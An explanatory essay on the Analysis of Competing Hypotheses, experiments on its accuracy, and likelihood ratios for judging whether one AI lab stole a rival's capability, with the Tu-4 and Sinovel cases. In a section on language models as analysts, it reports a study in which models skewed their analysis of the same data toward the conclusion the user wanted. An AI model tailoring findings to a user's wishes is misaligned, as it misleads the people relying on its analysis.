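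The program can also multiply scores instead of adding them. Each ordinary inconsistency of medium weight multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85, and the program then scales the scores to add up to 100 percent. With the three reports merged, independent work gets 39 percent, stolen code 33 percent and distillation 28 percent. These percentages depend on the 0.85, which is a setting in the program and is not based on anything about Brook. With 0.78, another available setting, independent work rises to 42 percent on the same evidence. Good and colleagues warn users not to confuse these scores with a detailed probability model.

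Heuer suggests a more demanding refinement, in which the analyst writes in each cell how probable the item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. These numbers would describe the case itself and give her likelihood ratios, but she would have to estimate each probability, often with little information.

### Objections to the logic

Simple counting treats all inconsistencies alike. In the Brook matrix, the failed experiments and the unrelated code each count one point against theft. But thieves might spend months failing to get someone else's code to run, so the notes are weak evidence against theft. Unrelated code would be much more surprising after a theft, unless Brook had rewritten it. Weights reduce this problem, but they don't help with the C entries, which also hide differences. Suppose an engineer left Aster for Brook shortly before Brook's breakthrough. Laboratories often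 hire from one another, so this is consistent with all three hypotheses, and an analyst might delete it in the fourth step. But such a move should be more common in cases of theft, so deleting it would discard useful evidence.

The count also leaves out base rates and discounts evidence that supports a hypothesis. Its results will therefore sometimes differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating a belief, especially when some hypotheses were much more likely than others at the outset (Dhami et al., 2019). Two explanations with one inconsistency each will tie, even if one is a hundred times as common as the other.

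Abram Demski had this problem when he built an example matrix for *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* and had to enter the prior probability as another item of evidence. Heuer's broad definition of evidence permits that, but the extra row adds only about a point, no matter how rare the hypothesis is.

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) make a related criticism, worrying that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Because she regards krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, she concludes that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But krypton is also used to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country full of pipelines she might well have detected it even without enrichment. Stech and Elsässer say that ACH doesn't draw her attention to this, because it has her ask how likely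 enrichment is given the gas, not how likely the gas is without enrichment.

This is partly unfair to Heuer. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, reply that his instructions are general enough to fit either reading. When he suggests putting probabilities in the cells, he also uses the right ones, the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis. An analyst who had listed pipeline testing as a hypothesis would have marked the krypton as consistent with it and seen that the gas did not settle which hypothesis was true. She would still have nowhere to record how common enrichment programmes are.

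The worry about deception is harder to answer. Stech and Elsässer note that a deceiver can fake evidence that usually accompanies an activity but is not necessary for it. ACH's scoring rule is easy to exploit, because planting one or two pieces of evidence inconsistent with the true hypothesis can be enough to change the ranking. Brook, for example, could fabricate eight months of research notes with far less work than the research would take.

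With their modified technique, analysts estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. This produces a list of observations that a deceiver would most need to hide or might want to fake, so analysts know where to look. Their work also distinguishes a single dishonest informant, who spoils one report, from an organised deception, which should distort many kinds of evidence in the same direction over time. In the Brook case, analysts could check whether the company's purchases, staffing and computer use match the research it says it did.

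Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, objects to the use of disproof itself. In science, a failed prediction can show that a theory is false, but passing a test does not make a theory probable. ACH favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and there may be little such evidence only because nobody has looked in the right place. In the invented case, nobody has asked whether Brook had enough computing power to train such a model by itself, so the hypothesis of independent development may be leading because it has not yet been put to its hardest test.

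Niemoczynski would instead choose the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence together. In his example, analysts must decide whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons, given ambiguous tremors, no radioactive traces, and new construction at known test sites. By his count, two items weigh against natural tremors and three against secret testing, so ACH favours natural tremors. When he rates how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, secret testing wins by 20 points to 15. The example shows how a count can miss a pattern across several items. But Niemoczynski chose the ratings himself, and his hypotheses overlap, because "India is not testing" and "the tremors are natural" can both be true. Adding up points for fit also brings back the problem Heuer was trying to avoid, because evidence that fits every hypothesis raises all their scores.

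Heuer had drawn a similar lesson from India's real nuclear tests in 1998, which American intelligence agencies failed to foresee after reporting no sign that any were coming. He says that before writing that there is no evidence of something, an analyst should ask whether she could realistically expect to see any if it were true. That question belongs to the second step, so an analyst who follows the whole procedure has some protection against Niemoczynski's objection, while one who only fills in the matrix and counts has none.

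### An aid to thought or a calculator

Defenders of ACH reply that most of these objections wrongly assume the matrix is meant to make the decision. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," Heuer writes in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He says an analyst who disagrees with the ranking must have left out something that influences her thinking, and should add it. The exercise gives her a fairer look at explanations she would have neglected and a record of how she reached her conclusion.

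That record is useful in an argument. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether Brook stole the capability. By comparing their matrices, they might find that they differ only on whether the research notes are genuine. Investigating the notes is more likely to settle the disagreement than arguing about whether Brook is the sort of company that steals.

Demski gives another reason to value the comparison more than the score. Heuer found that analysts asked to state their assumptions tended to insist they had none and that their conclusions followed directly from the data. They began to notice their assumptions when they had to compare a conclusion with alternatives.

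More rigorous methods exist, but they are harder to use. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) shows how to represent an ACH problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Such a network can include base rates and record that three reports came from one official. Pope and Jøsang's version also includes base rates and calculates how diagnostic each item of evidence is, but it needs software because the calculations would take too long by hand. Good and colleagues, who call ACH "at best a guide to thinking", argue that the probabilities a full model needs are seldom available and that trusting a program one doesn't understand is also risky.

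This is a good defence of ACH as long as people use it that way, but a reader who sees only the final ranking can still mistake it for a result. Automation may make that more common. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well language models generate hypotheses, includes ACH among its methods and summarises the scoring as "least disconfirming evidence wins". That rule uses ACH as a calculator, which Heuer told analysts not to do.

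The defence also has a drawback. If the analyst can keep adding items until the matrix supports her view, the method will not stop her from accusing Brook when she has already made up her mind. It only records what she did, which helps if a colleague reads the record and is willing to object. Experiments can test whether analysts who follow the steps reach more accurate conclusions.

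## What experiments show about the technique

Researchers have run only a handful of controlled experiments on ACH, and most found little or no benefit. The experiments are small and artificial, so they do not settle whether the technique is worth using, but they give good reason to doubt that filling in a matrix makes an analyst's conclusion more likely to be right.

### Confirmation bias

ACH is mainly meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a favoured explanation and give it too much weight. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested whether ACH reduces this bias. Their participants were 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They read about a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa and judged three explanations: a crewman had rammed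 the gunpowder in too hard, friction had ignited it, or the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. Twelve participants used ACH after a short tutorial, and the other twelve simply read the evidence.

The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, while all four batches together favoured friction. Neither group adjusted enough to the later evidence. At the end, the ACH users gave ramming an average of 36 points and friction 32, while the others gave them 43 and 29. The ACH users moved further towards friction, but individual answers varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

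To measure confirmation bias, the researchers compared how strongly people believed an explanation with how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH therefore seemed to reduce confirmation bias in novices but not in the professionals it was designed for.

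However, each of those four groups had only five to seven people. The ACH users also rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated all of it at the end. The researchers found no sign that the delay mattered, but they could check this only among the experienced analysts. They could not measure accuracy because nobody has established what caused the explosion. The same experiment appeared in a 2008 journal article by Lehner and colleagues, so the two publications count as one test.

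*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) summarises an experiment by Whitesmith (2019), who tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Her scenario drew on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which participants received the evidence. Suspicion of deception had the largest effect on how credible participants found a piece of information. Her sample was so small that she would have missed a medium-sized benefit more than half the time.

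Analysts may also need less correction than Heuer supposed. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems in which each way of weighing the evidence led to a different pattern of answers. About 66 percent balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. The researchers then changed the credibility of the evidence enough that participants should have changed their answers. Of those who had balanced the evidence, 98 percent did so, compared with 73 percent of those who had relied on supporting evidence and 33 percent of those who had relied on contrary evidence. The last group had only nine people, but its poor result suggests that looking only for disproof can be as narrow as looking only for support.

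The same researchers tested the layout of the table on 161 staff and students at a British university. With Heuer's layout, most people relied only on supporting evidence, but most did not when the researchers turned the table so that each hypothesis had its own row. Turning the table takes an analyst no extra work, but a single experiment with two hypotheses per problem is weak evidence for doing it.

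### Accuracy

In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem whose answer the researchers could calculate. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. Half had just been trained in ACH and had to follow its eight steps. The other half were trained only after the experiment and could work however they liked.

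The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. For example, the detainee was under 40, as were 90 percent of the people in the two largest tribes but only 10 percent in the other two. Combining all the traits by Bayes' theorem, and treating them as independent, gives the tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, respectively.

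The ACH users' answers were off by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other analysts' by 21, though the difference could be due to chance. Both groups gave probabilities for the four tribes that added up to more than the possible 100 percent, averaging 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. The ACH users did not rank the tribes significantly better either, which weakens the possible defense that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities.

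Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have been off by only 13.5 points. One who used each tribe's share of the population would have been off by 9.5 points, although she would have ranked the wrong tribe first.

ACH did make analysts much better at one part of the task, judging which traits were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows makes analysts think about each piece of evidence, but that ACH then gives them only a crude rule for combining the pieces. If they are right, analysts should keep the row-by-row comparison and stop relying on the count of inconsistencies.

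Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written notes of the same 50 analysts and found that those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. Most of them broke the rule that only evidence against a hypothesis should affect its ranking. The trained analysts were also less likely than the untrained ones to use the tribes' shares of the population, which ACH does not ask for.

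About 80 percent of the untrained analysts arranged the information in a similar table without being told to, so the experiment mostly compared two ways of using a table rather than a table with unaided intuition. Its results count against ACH's instructions more than against setting out hypotheses and evidence on paper.

### Vague, worthless and repeated evidence

Real analysts seldom have exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence closer to what an investigator might see. The participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist in each of six invented cases. Each case included a background check that rated one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with official reliability grades. Some participants used a version of ACH, and others used no particular technique.

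These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements were consistent. The cases came in pairs with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped. Someone who gave "gang member" 70 percent in one case should have given "street artist" 70 percent in the other. The average discrepancy was 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is only weak evidence that ACH makes judgements less consistent, but it does not support the common belief that a fixed procedure makes them more consistent.

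The ACH users also gave weight to claims from informants they thought were as likely to be wrong as right. Such claims should favour neither hypothesis, but in the participants' matrices they had about a third of the effect of claims the participants considered certain to be true. An analyst with the same habit would let a rumour from a source she cannot assess strengthen the case for theft.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment, which they ran with Irwin, where ACH users treated two clues that always occurred together as independent. The users did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The ranking in the Brook example depended on noticing that three reports came from one official, and this experiment suggests that many people would miss that.

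### What the experiments leave out

In the experiments, people worked alone for a short time on unfamiliar problems, and no colleague read their work. The researchers supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, so they learned little about ACH's first two steps, in which analysts look for explanations they have neglected and ask what evidence is missing. A problem with a calculable answer also leaves out much of what makes an accusation of theft difficult to judge, such as forged documents or a true explanation that nobody has thought of. The findings on probability judgements come largely from one circle of researchers, and Mandel wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the papers.

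Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This argument is convincing about the scoring, because vaguer evidence will not make a crude count more accurate. It is less convincing about the search for neglected hypotheses, because their task left none to find.

In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues compared intelligence publications and found that those using structured analytic techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. Broader coverage could keep analysts from leaving out the true hypothesis. But analysts may choose these techniques when they already have a broad question or plenty of time, so the comparison does not show that the techniques caused the broader coverage. The techniques also did not always make the reasoning easier to check, because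 in some publications readers could not see the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique.

Comparing matrices could plausibly help a team settle its disagreements, but the evidence is poor. Mandel and colleagues point out that one of the few group experiments, by Convertino and others in 2008, had no control group. They also describe how scoring can create disagreement among analysts who see the evidence in the same way. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against theft and three count more heavily against independent work. Points count against a hypothesis, so the one with fewer points leads. Each analyst gives theft five points. The first doubles the points for all three heavier items, so independent work gets six and theft leads. The second doubles only two, so the hypotheses tie at five. The third uses double points only for near-certain disproof, so independent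 work gets three and leads.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) use the term "noise neglect" for the intelligence agencies' failure to consider that their techniques may add this kind of variation. Their other main criticism is that many biases have an opposite, so a technique meant to reduce one may cause the other. Agencies worry about overconfidence, for example, but Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were not confident enough. Telling those analysts to be more cautious would have made their forecasts worse. Similarly, an analyst who has learned to distrust accusations of theft may start explaining away good evidence of it. Agencies would need to measure which way their analysts err before trying to correct them.

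### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues considerably improved the accuracy of their 50 analysts' answers without changing how the analysts worked. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged the results.

In an invented example, two analysts estimate how likely each of three explanations is to be the main source of Brook's improvement. A full calculation from the evidence would give stolen code 20 percent, distillation 30 percent and independent work 50 percent. Each analyst's estimates add up to 150 percent, so dividing each number by 1.5 brings the total to 100 percent.

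| | Code stolen | Outputs distilled | Independent work | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst's estimates | 60 | 45 | 45 | 20 |
| First analyst, corrected | 40 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Second analyst's estimates | 15 | 45 | 90 | 20 |
| Second analyst, corrected | 10 | 30 | 60 | 7 |
| **Average of the corrected estimates** | **25** | **30** | **45** | **3** |

The correction helps because both analysts' estimates were too high overall. Averaging helps because one overestimates theft and the other underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel.

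In the experiment, correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61 percent. Mandel and colleagues used a slightly different correction, which finds the closest set of numbers that add up to 100 percent. For estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30, it subtracts 5 from each. They calculated that simple division would have done a little better. The correction helped the ACH users about twice as much as the others, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. Averaging the estimates of just three people gave most of the benefit of averaging, and a laboratory or agency could easily assemble a group of that size.

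Part of this improvement is only weak evidence of the analysts' skill. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, because many random guesses average out to about 25 percent per tribe, which is closer to the truth than most single guesses. An error of 9 points is also hardly better than the 9.5 that anyone could have achieved by copying the population shares. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do, so it must have brought out some real knowledge that was hard to see in any one analyst's answers.

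Averaging analysts' estimates cannot remove an error they all share. If they all trust the same mistaken official, the average will be wrong too. So they should make their estimates separately, before discussing the case, and check whether they rely on the same sources.

Other statistical methods are harder to apply to accusations of theft. Mandel and colleagues cite work by Stastny and Lehner on a classified US prediction market, where analysts made forecasts and could see the group's combined estimate. These forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had made on the same questions by conventional means. Agencies can also correct habitual underconfidence by making cautious forecasts more extreme, but they need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to know how much to adjust them. Outsiders seldom learn for certain whether a laboratory copied a capability, so such a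 record would take a long time to build.

### Language models as analysts

Analysts can now ask a language model to list hypotheses, fill in a matrix or judge the evidence. The model's answers may lean towards the conclusion its user seems to want, even though it has no career to protect. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models for this bias. They created data on prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, in which the merger raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and did not raise them in three others. Each model analysed the data many times. In some runs the user asked it to determine the effect of the merger. In others the user wrote, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger", or asked it to show that they did.

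The data were the same each time, so the estimates should not have depended on what the user wanted. But the models that were most accurate when asked neutrally often shifted the most. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all estimated much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that there were none. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can produce a wider range of defensible analyses, so it has more room to choose one that gives the desired answer. It may also be better at inferring what the user wants.

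Stronger models released since then may behave differently. A user who writes "I want to show" is also arguably asking for an advocate and not an analyst, though people who investigate a rival often phrase their questions that way without meaning to. An employee of the laboratory that lost its lead might well ask a model to find the evidence that Brook stole its code. She could check for this problem by giving the model the same evidence in a separate conversation and asking it to show that Brook worked independently. If the model supports both conclusions with equal confidence, its answer depends more on her question than on the evidence.

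Structured techniques do not reliably make language models better analysts either. *Before the Action* tested 15 models on 988 cases, such as server failures and industrial accidents, with the experts' conclusions removed. The models proposed hypotheses, first directly and then with a library of 12 structured techniques that included ACH. A language model compared the answers in pairs, and its ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. Better models did not consistently benefit more or less than weaker ones.

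The techniques did harm partly by leading models to narrow their list of candidate hypotheses. In an accusation of theft, that could remove the true explanation before anyone had examined it. However, the ratings measure how useful and well supported the hypotheses were, not how often they were true. The models could also choose among the techniques, so the results do not isolate the effect of ACH.

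Some newer tools build the structure into software. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system that breaks a question into a tree of smaller claims, has a language model assess them, and combines the results. The system prompts the model to add claims that are independent of one another, but if the model overlooks a shared source, one official's statement could still count several times. *GroundWork* evaluates its tool with worked scenarios and comments from experts. Such feedback can show whether analysts find the tool useful, but not whether it makes their conclusions more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to give people cases with known answers and compare those who use the tool with those who do not, as they did with ACH.

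## How strongly an indicator separates theft from independent work

In the experiment with the four tribes, analysts who used ACH judged well which evidence was useful, but then combined it badly. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a way to combine it. Odds compare two hypotheses directly. Odds of 1 to 4 on theft mean one case of theft for every four of independent work, or a probability of 20 percent. The rule is:

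posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers an item of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The analyst can take the prior odds from past cases, but the 1 to 4 used here and the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose a rival's score on a difficult benchmark jumps by a surprising amount in 80 percent of thefts, but also in 60 percent of cases of independent work, because real advances surprise people too. Suppose also that one of the leader's unreleased internal files turns up inside the rival's product in only 20 percent of thefts, because most thieves would remove it, and in 0.1 percent of cases of independent work.

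| Finding | Probability if theft | Probability if independent | Likelihood ratio | Odds on theft, starting at 1 to 4 | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising benchmark jump | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Internal file found | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| Internal file not found | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.8 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

The file is far better evidence than the jump, even though the jump is four times as common in thefts. An analyst who asks only how well each finding fits theft will rank them in the wrong order. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer compares evidence like the jump to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

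If investigators don't find the file, the probability that the accused laboratory stole the capability falls by only three percentage points, because most thieves would not have left the file there either.

A very high ratio depends on a very small number, here the 0.001. If examiners have a 1 percent chance of reporting such a file when there is none, the ratio drops from 200 to about 19, and the probability of theft drops from 98 to 83 percent. Having a second expert confirm that the file is the leader's would help more than finding several further indicators like the benchmark jump.

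### The fourth aircraft over Moscow

In 1944, three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the time, landed near Vladivostok after running into trouble on missions against Japan. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's team took one apart, kept another on the ground for reference, and gave the third to test pilots.

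A German newspaper reported the project in November 1946. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, most aviation experts dismissed the report because they thought Soviet industry was incapable of it. Many were then astonished to hear that the Soviet government had tried to buy wheels, tyres and brakes for B-29s. But a country with three ageing B-29s might want spare tyres even if it wasn't building more, so the size of the order would have been more informative than its existence.

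On 3 August 1947, foreign military attachés at an air show near Moscow watched three bombers that looked like B-29s fly past. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Western observers at first believed, and hoped, that these were the American B-29s the Soviets had interned. This was reasonable, because the Soviets had kept three B-29s, so seeing three was about as likely whether or not a Soviet factory had built a copy. Then a fourth aircraft flew past with the same wings and tail but the body of an airliner. It could not have been one of the interned bombers, and the observers concluded that the Soviet Union was producing its own.

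They were right, but the airliner was weaker evidence than it looked. Ingenium explains that Tupolev had fitted a new body to the wings and tail of the B-29 his team had taken apart, so the airliner did not show that Soviet industry could make the wings. The number of aircraft was better evidence, because four aircraft need four sets of wings and only three B-29s had landed intact. At least one of the bombers was therefore probably new. However, a fourth B-29 had crashed nearby, and an observer who knew this would have had to consider whether Soviet engineers could have rebuilt it.

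To judge whether the Soviets designed the Tu-4 bomber themselves or copied an American one, an analyst would look for details that serve no purpose. Any long-range bomber needs large wings and powerful engines, so separate designers will arrive at similar ones. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the Tu-4 also reproduced a repair patch on the American plane's fuselage, which an independent designer would have had no reason to include. Differences, such as the Tu-4's Soviet engines and cannon, are less informative because someone copying a machine will also use their own parts where they have suitable ones.

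### The turbine that kept turning

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, wrote the software that controlled wind turbines made by its largest customer, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. In 2010, AMSC engineers noticed that someone had apparently altered the software on a turbine in the Gobi Desert. Josh Mayers, who later led the FBI's investigation, recounts in the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection's *Brand Protection Stories* (2021) that AMSC did not want to offend Sinovel. AMSC added encryption and a time limit to its software and kept doing business with Sinovel.

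In March 2011, Sinovel began refusing AMSC's shipments. That June, three AMSC technicians climbed a turbine in the Gobi on which the company had been testing new software. The software should have stopped the turbine weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012) reports that the technicians sent a copy of the software to AMSC's research centre in Austria. Engineers there concluded that the turbine was running a stolen version of their program. AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, says in CBS News' *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016) that the company had not yet released that version.

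A turbine that doesn't shut down on command may just have a fault, which is what the technicians had gone to investigate. Unreleased software is much stronger evidence of theft, but its presence could have been innocent, because AMSC had been testing new software on the turbine. The alterations were harder to explain because they indicated that whoever made them had AMSC's source code, the editable form of the program, which the company kept on a server not connected to the internet.

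AMSC's investigators narrowed the search to three employees. The turbine's log files showed that someone had uploaded the altered code on 2 June and 10 June, when two of the three were outside China. The third, Dejan Karabasevic, had given notice in March but was still reading his company e-mail, from IP addresses that matched Sinovel's offices and wind farms. He might have had an innocent reason to visit a customer he knew well. But the investigators also recovered hundreds of messages from his laptop, including one in which he sent the source code to Sinovel. He confessed to the Austrian police, and a $1.7 million contract with Sinovel was found in a locked closet in his Beijing apartment.

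The FBI then looked for the same software in four turbines that Sinovel had supplied to Massachusetts. Agents searched them at night under the pretence of a grid inspection, because Sinovel might have used its internet access to the turbines to put the licensed software back. The software they found matched the version Karabasevic had modified in Beijing, not the version AMSC had licensed or the version he had originally taken. A paying customer could have had the licensed software, and a mistake by AMSC might have explained the unreleased software, but neither a purchase nor a mistake would explain Karabasevic's changes. The match was evidence that Sinovel had taken the software and was using it.

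Sinovel also had a motive, but this was much weaker evidence. Turbine prices were falling, and Riley and Vance report that AMSC's products rose from about 12 percent of the cost of a Sinovel turbine in 2008 to 18 percent in 2011. An expensive supplier gives a customer a reason to steal the technology or to develop its own.

According to Power Magazine, Sinovel claimed that it had developed the disputed technology, which keeps turbines running when grid voltage dips, through its own research, and that it had proposed the improvements to AMSC "years ago". Dated documents could have helped to check both claims, though an old proposal would show only that Sinovel had the idea, not that it wrote the software. WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) reports that Sinovel argued in court that no evidence showed Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, and that AMSC had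 protected it poorly. These arguments concern permission and security, and do not explain how his modifications came to be in Massachusetts.

A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million and found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

### Indicators in an AI case

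AI laboratories leave similar traces, and nearly all of these traces have an innocent explanation. The more common a trace's innocent explanation is among laboratories that did not steal anything, the closer the trace's likelihood ratio is to 1.

| Indicator | What might suggest theft | Innocent explanation that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | An employee copied many internal files shortly before joining the rival | The files were part of a normal handover or backup |
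| Unreleased artefacts | The leader's internal file, code name or programming error appears in the rival's product | The leader had published it by accident, or both laboratories took it from the same open code |
| Dated research notes and failed runs | The rival has none from before it could have copied the leader | The team was small and kept poor records |
| Publication trail | The rival had published nothing on the subject before its model appeared | Laboratories often keep their most valuable work secret |
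| Hiring | An engineer who knew the leader's methods joined just before the breakthrough | Laboratories often hire from one another, and general skill is lawful to bring |
| Release timing | The rival caught up sooner than seems possible | It had started before the leader's release |
| Compute | too few known chips to train such a model | more efficient training, or chips that outsiders do not know about |
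| Similar outputs | answers that resemble the leader's | web pages full of the leader's answers in the training data |

Most of these indicators are useful only when they are specific. "An engineer changed employer" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while "an engineer copied the training code on Friday and started work at the rival on Monday" has a high one, because few innocent engineers do that. Release timing, which also became part of the argument over Kimi K3, is useful only if the analyst knows when the rival began work, and outsiders rarely do.

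### Setting indicators before looking

An analyst should write down her indicators before examining the rival's product. For each one, she should record where she will look, what will count as a match, and how probable a match would be under each hypothesis. If she estimates the probabilities after finding a match, she will be tempted to choose numbers that make it look important.

A fixed list of features also makes it harder to mistake coincidence for theft. If an analyst compares 100 features of two models, and each has a 5 percent chance of matching by accident, she should expect five matches even if the rival developed its model independently. If she reports only the most striking match and leaves out the 95 features that differed, her readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

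The definition of a match has to be narrow. For example, "one of these 20 internal file names, none of which appears on the public web" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas almost anything could count as "file names similar to the leader's."

AMSC's time limit was meant to protect its software, but such a limit also works as an indicator set in advance, because software that runs past its limit needs an explanation. A laboratory can deliberately create an indicator by placing a long, meaningless string of characters in its internal code. An independent developer would almost never produce the same string. The laboratory has to record where it put the string and keep checking that it hasn't leaked, because once the string is public, anyone might pick it up.

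Investigators will also find things that were not on any list, which they can treat as leads and test elsewhere. The software in the Gobi turbine was one such lead. By the time the FBI searched the Massachusetts turbines, agents knew which versions they were looking for and what each would mean, so that search was a much better test.

### Indicators that share a cause

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of two indicators only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one would not make the other more likely. Indicators often don't meet this condition. If a rival's scores jump on three programming benchmarks and each jump has a ratio of 1.3, multiplying the three ratios gives about 2.2. But a model that improves on one such benchmark usually improves on the others, whatever the reason, so the three jumps are little more informative than one.

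Multiplying the ratios of related indicators is a more serious error when the indicators are strong. Suppose a rival's training method closely resembles the leader's secret one, and its engineers use the leader's private nicknames for the steps. Each indicator occurs in 50 percent of thefts and 5 percent of cases of independent work, so each has a ratio of 10. Starting from odds of theft of 1 to 20, an analyst who multiplies both ratios gets 5 to 1, or 83 percent. But a single former employee of the leader could account for both indicators from memory, without having taken any files. Once the analyst knows about the similar method, she might expect to hear the nicknames 80 percent of the time, whether the case is theft or independent work. The second ratio is then 1, and the odds of theft are 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

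To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the analyst takes the indicators in order and estimates how probable each one is, given the hypothesis and the indicators she has already counted. If she can't estimate that, she should group indicators that might have the same cause and count only the strongest in each group.

The evidence against Karabasevic was strong partly because it came from different places: a turbine's log, an e-mail server, a laptop and a closet. One innocent event could easily explain the evidence from two of them, but it is hard to think of one that would explain all four.

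### What a missing sign is worth

According to Heuer, expected evidence might be missing because the event did not happen, it does not normally leave visible traces, someone is hiding the traces, or nobody has looked.

The likelihood ratio shows how much these reasons matter. In the earlier example, a search of the rival's product would find the leader's file in only 20 percent of thefts, so finding nothing has a ratio of 0.8. If an inspector could instead search the rival's servers without warning, and would find the file in 95 percent of thefts, finding nothing would have a ratio of 0.05 and the odds on theft would fall from 1:4 to 1:80. That would almost clear the rival, because the inspector would very probably have found the file if there had been a theft.

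An empty search result is weaker evidence of innocence if the rival was warned. If the rival hears of the inspection and has a week to delete files, the inspector might find the file in only 30 percent of thefts, which brings the ratio for an empty result back to 0.7. This is why the FBI searched the turbines secretly. A government that publicly accuses a laboratory before preserving the evidence makes any later search less informative, which also harms an innocent laboratory that wants to clear its name.

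Outsiders are usually in the weakest position to judge. The University of Virginia analysts, for example, had only the lack of secondary signs as evidence when they considered whether DeepSeek had stolen model weights. If outsiders would see such signs in only one theft in ten, the absence of signs has a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

Similarly, a missing publication trail doesn't help separate theft from independent work if the laboratory never publishes its methods, because the absence is equally likely under both hypotheses. It is stronger evidence of theft when the laboratory normally publishes everything and has left out only the disputed capability, though the laboratory may have considered its own discovery too valuable to share.

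### Deception

Eight years after the Tu-4 appeared, another Moscow air show misled Western observers. In July 1955, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Soviets flew the same ten bombers over the reviewing stand six times. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* gives a different count of about 28 aircraft and says the CIA used it to project a fleet of 800 by 1960. The Soviet Union built about 93 of these bombers. It is still unclear whether Moscow intended the deception or Western analysts misled themselves.

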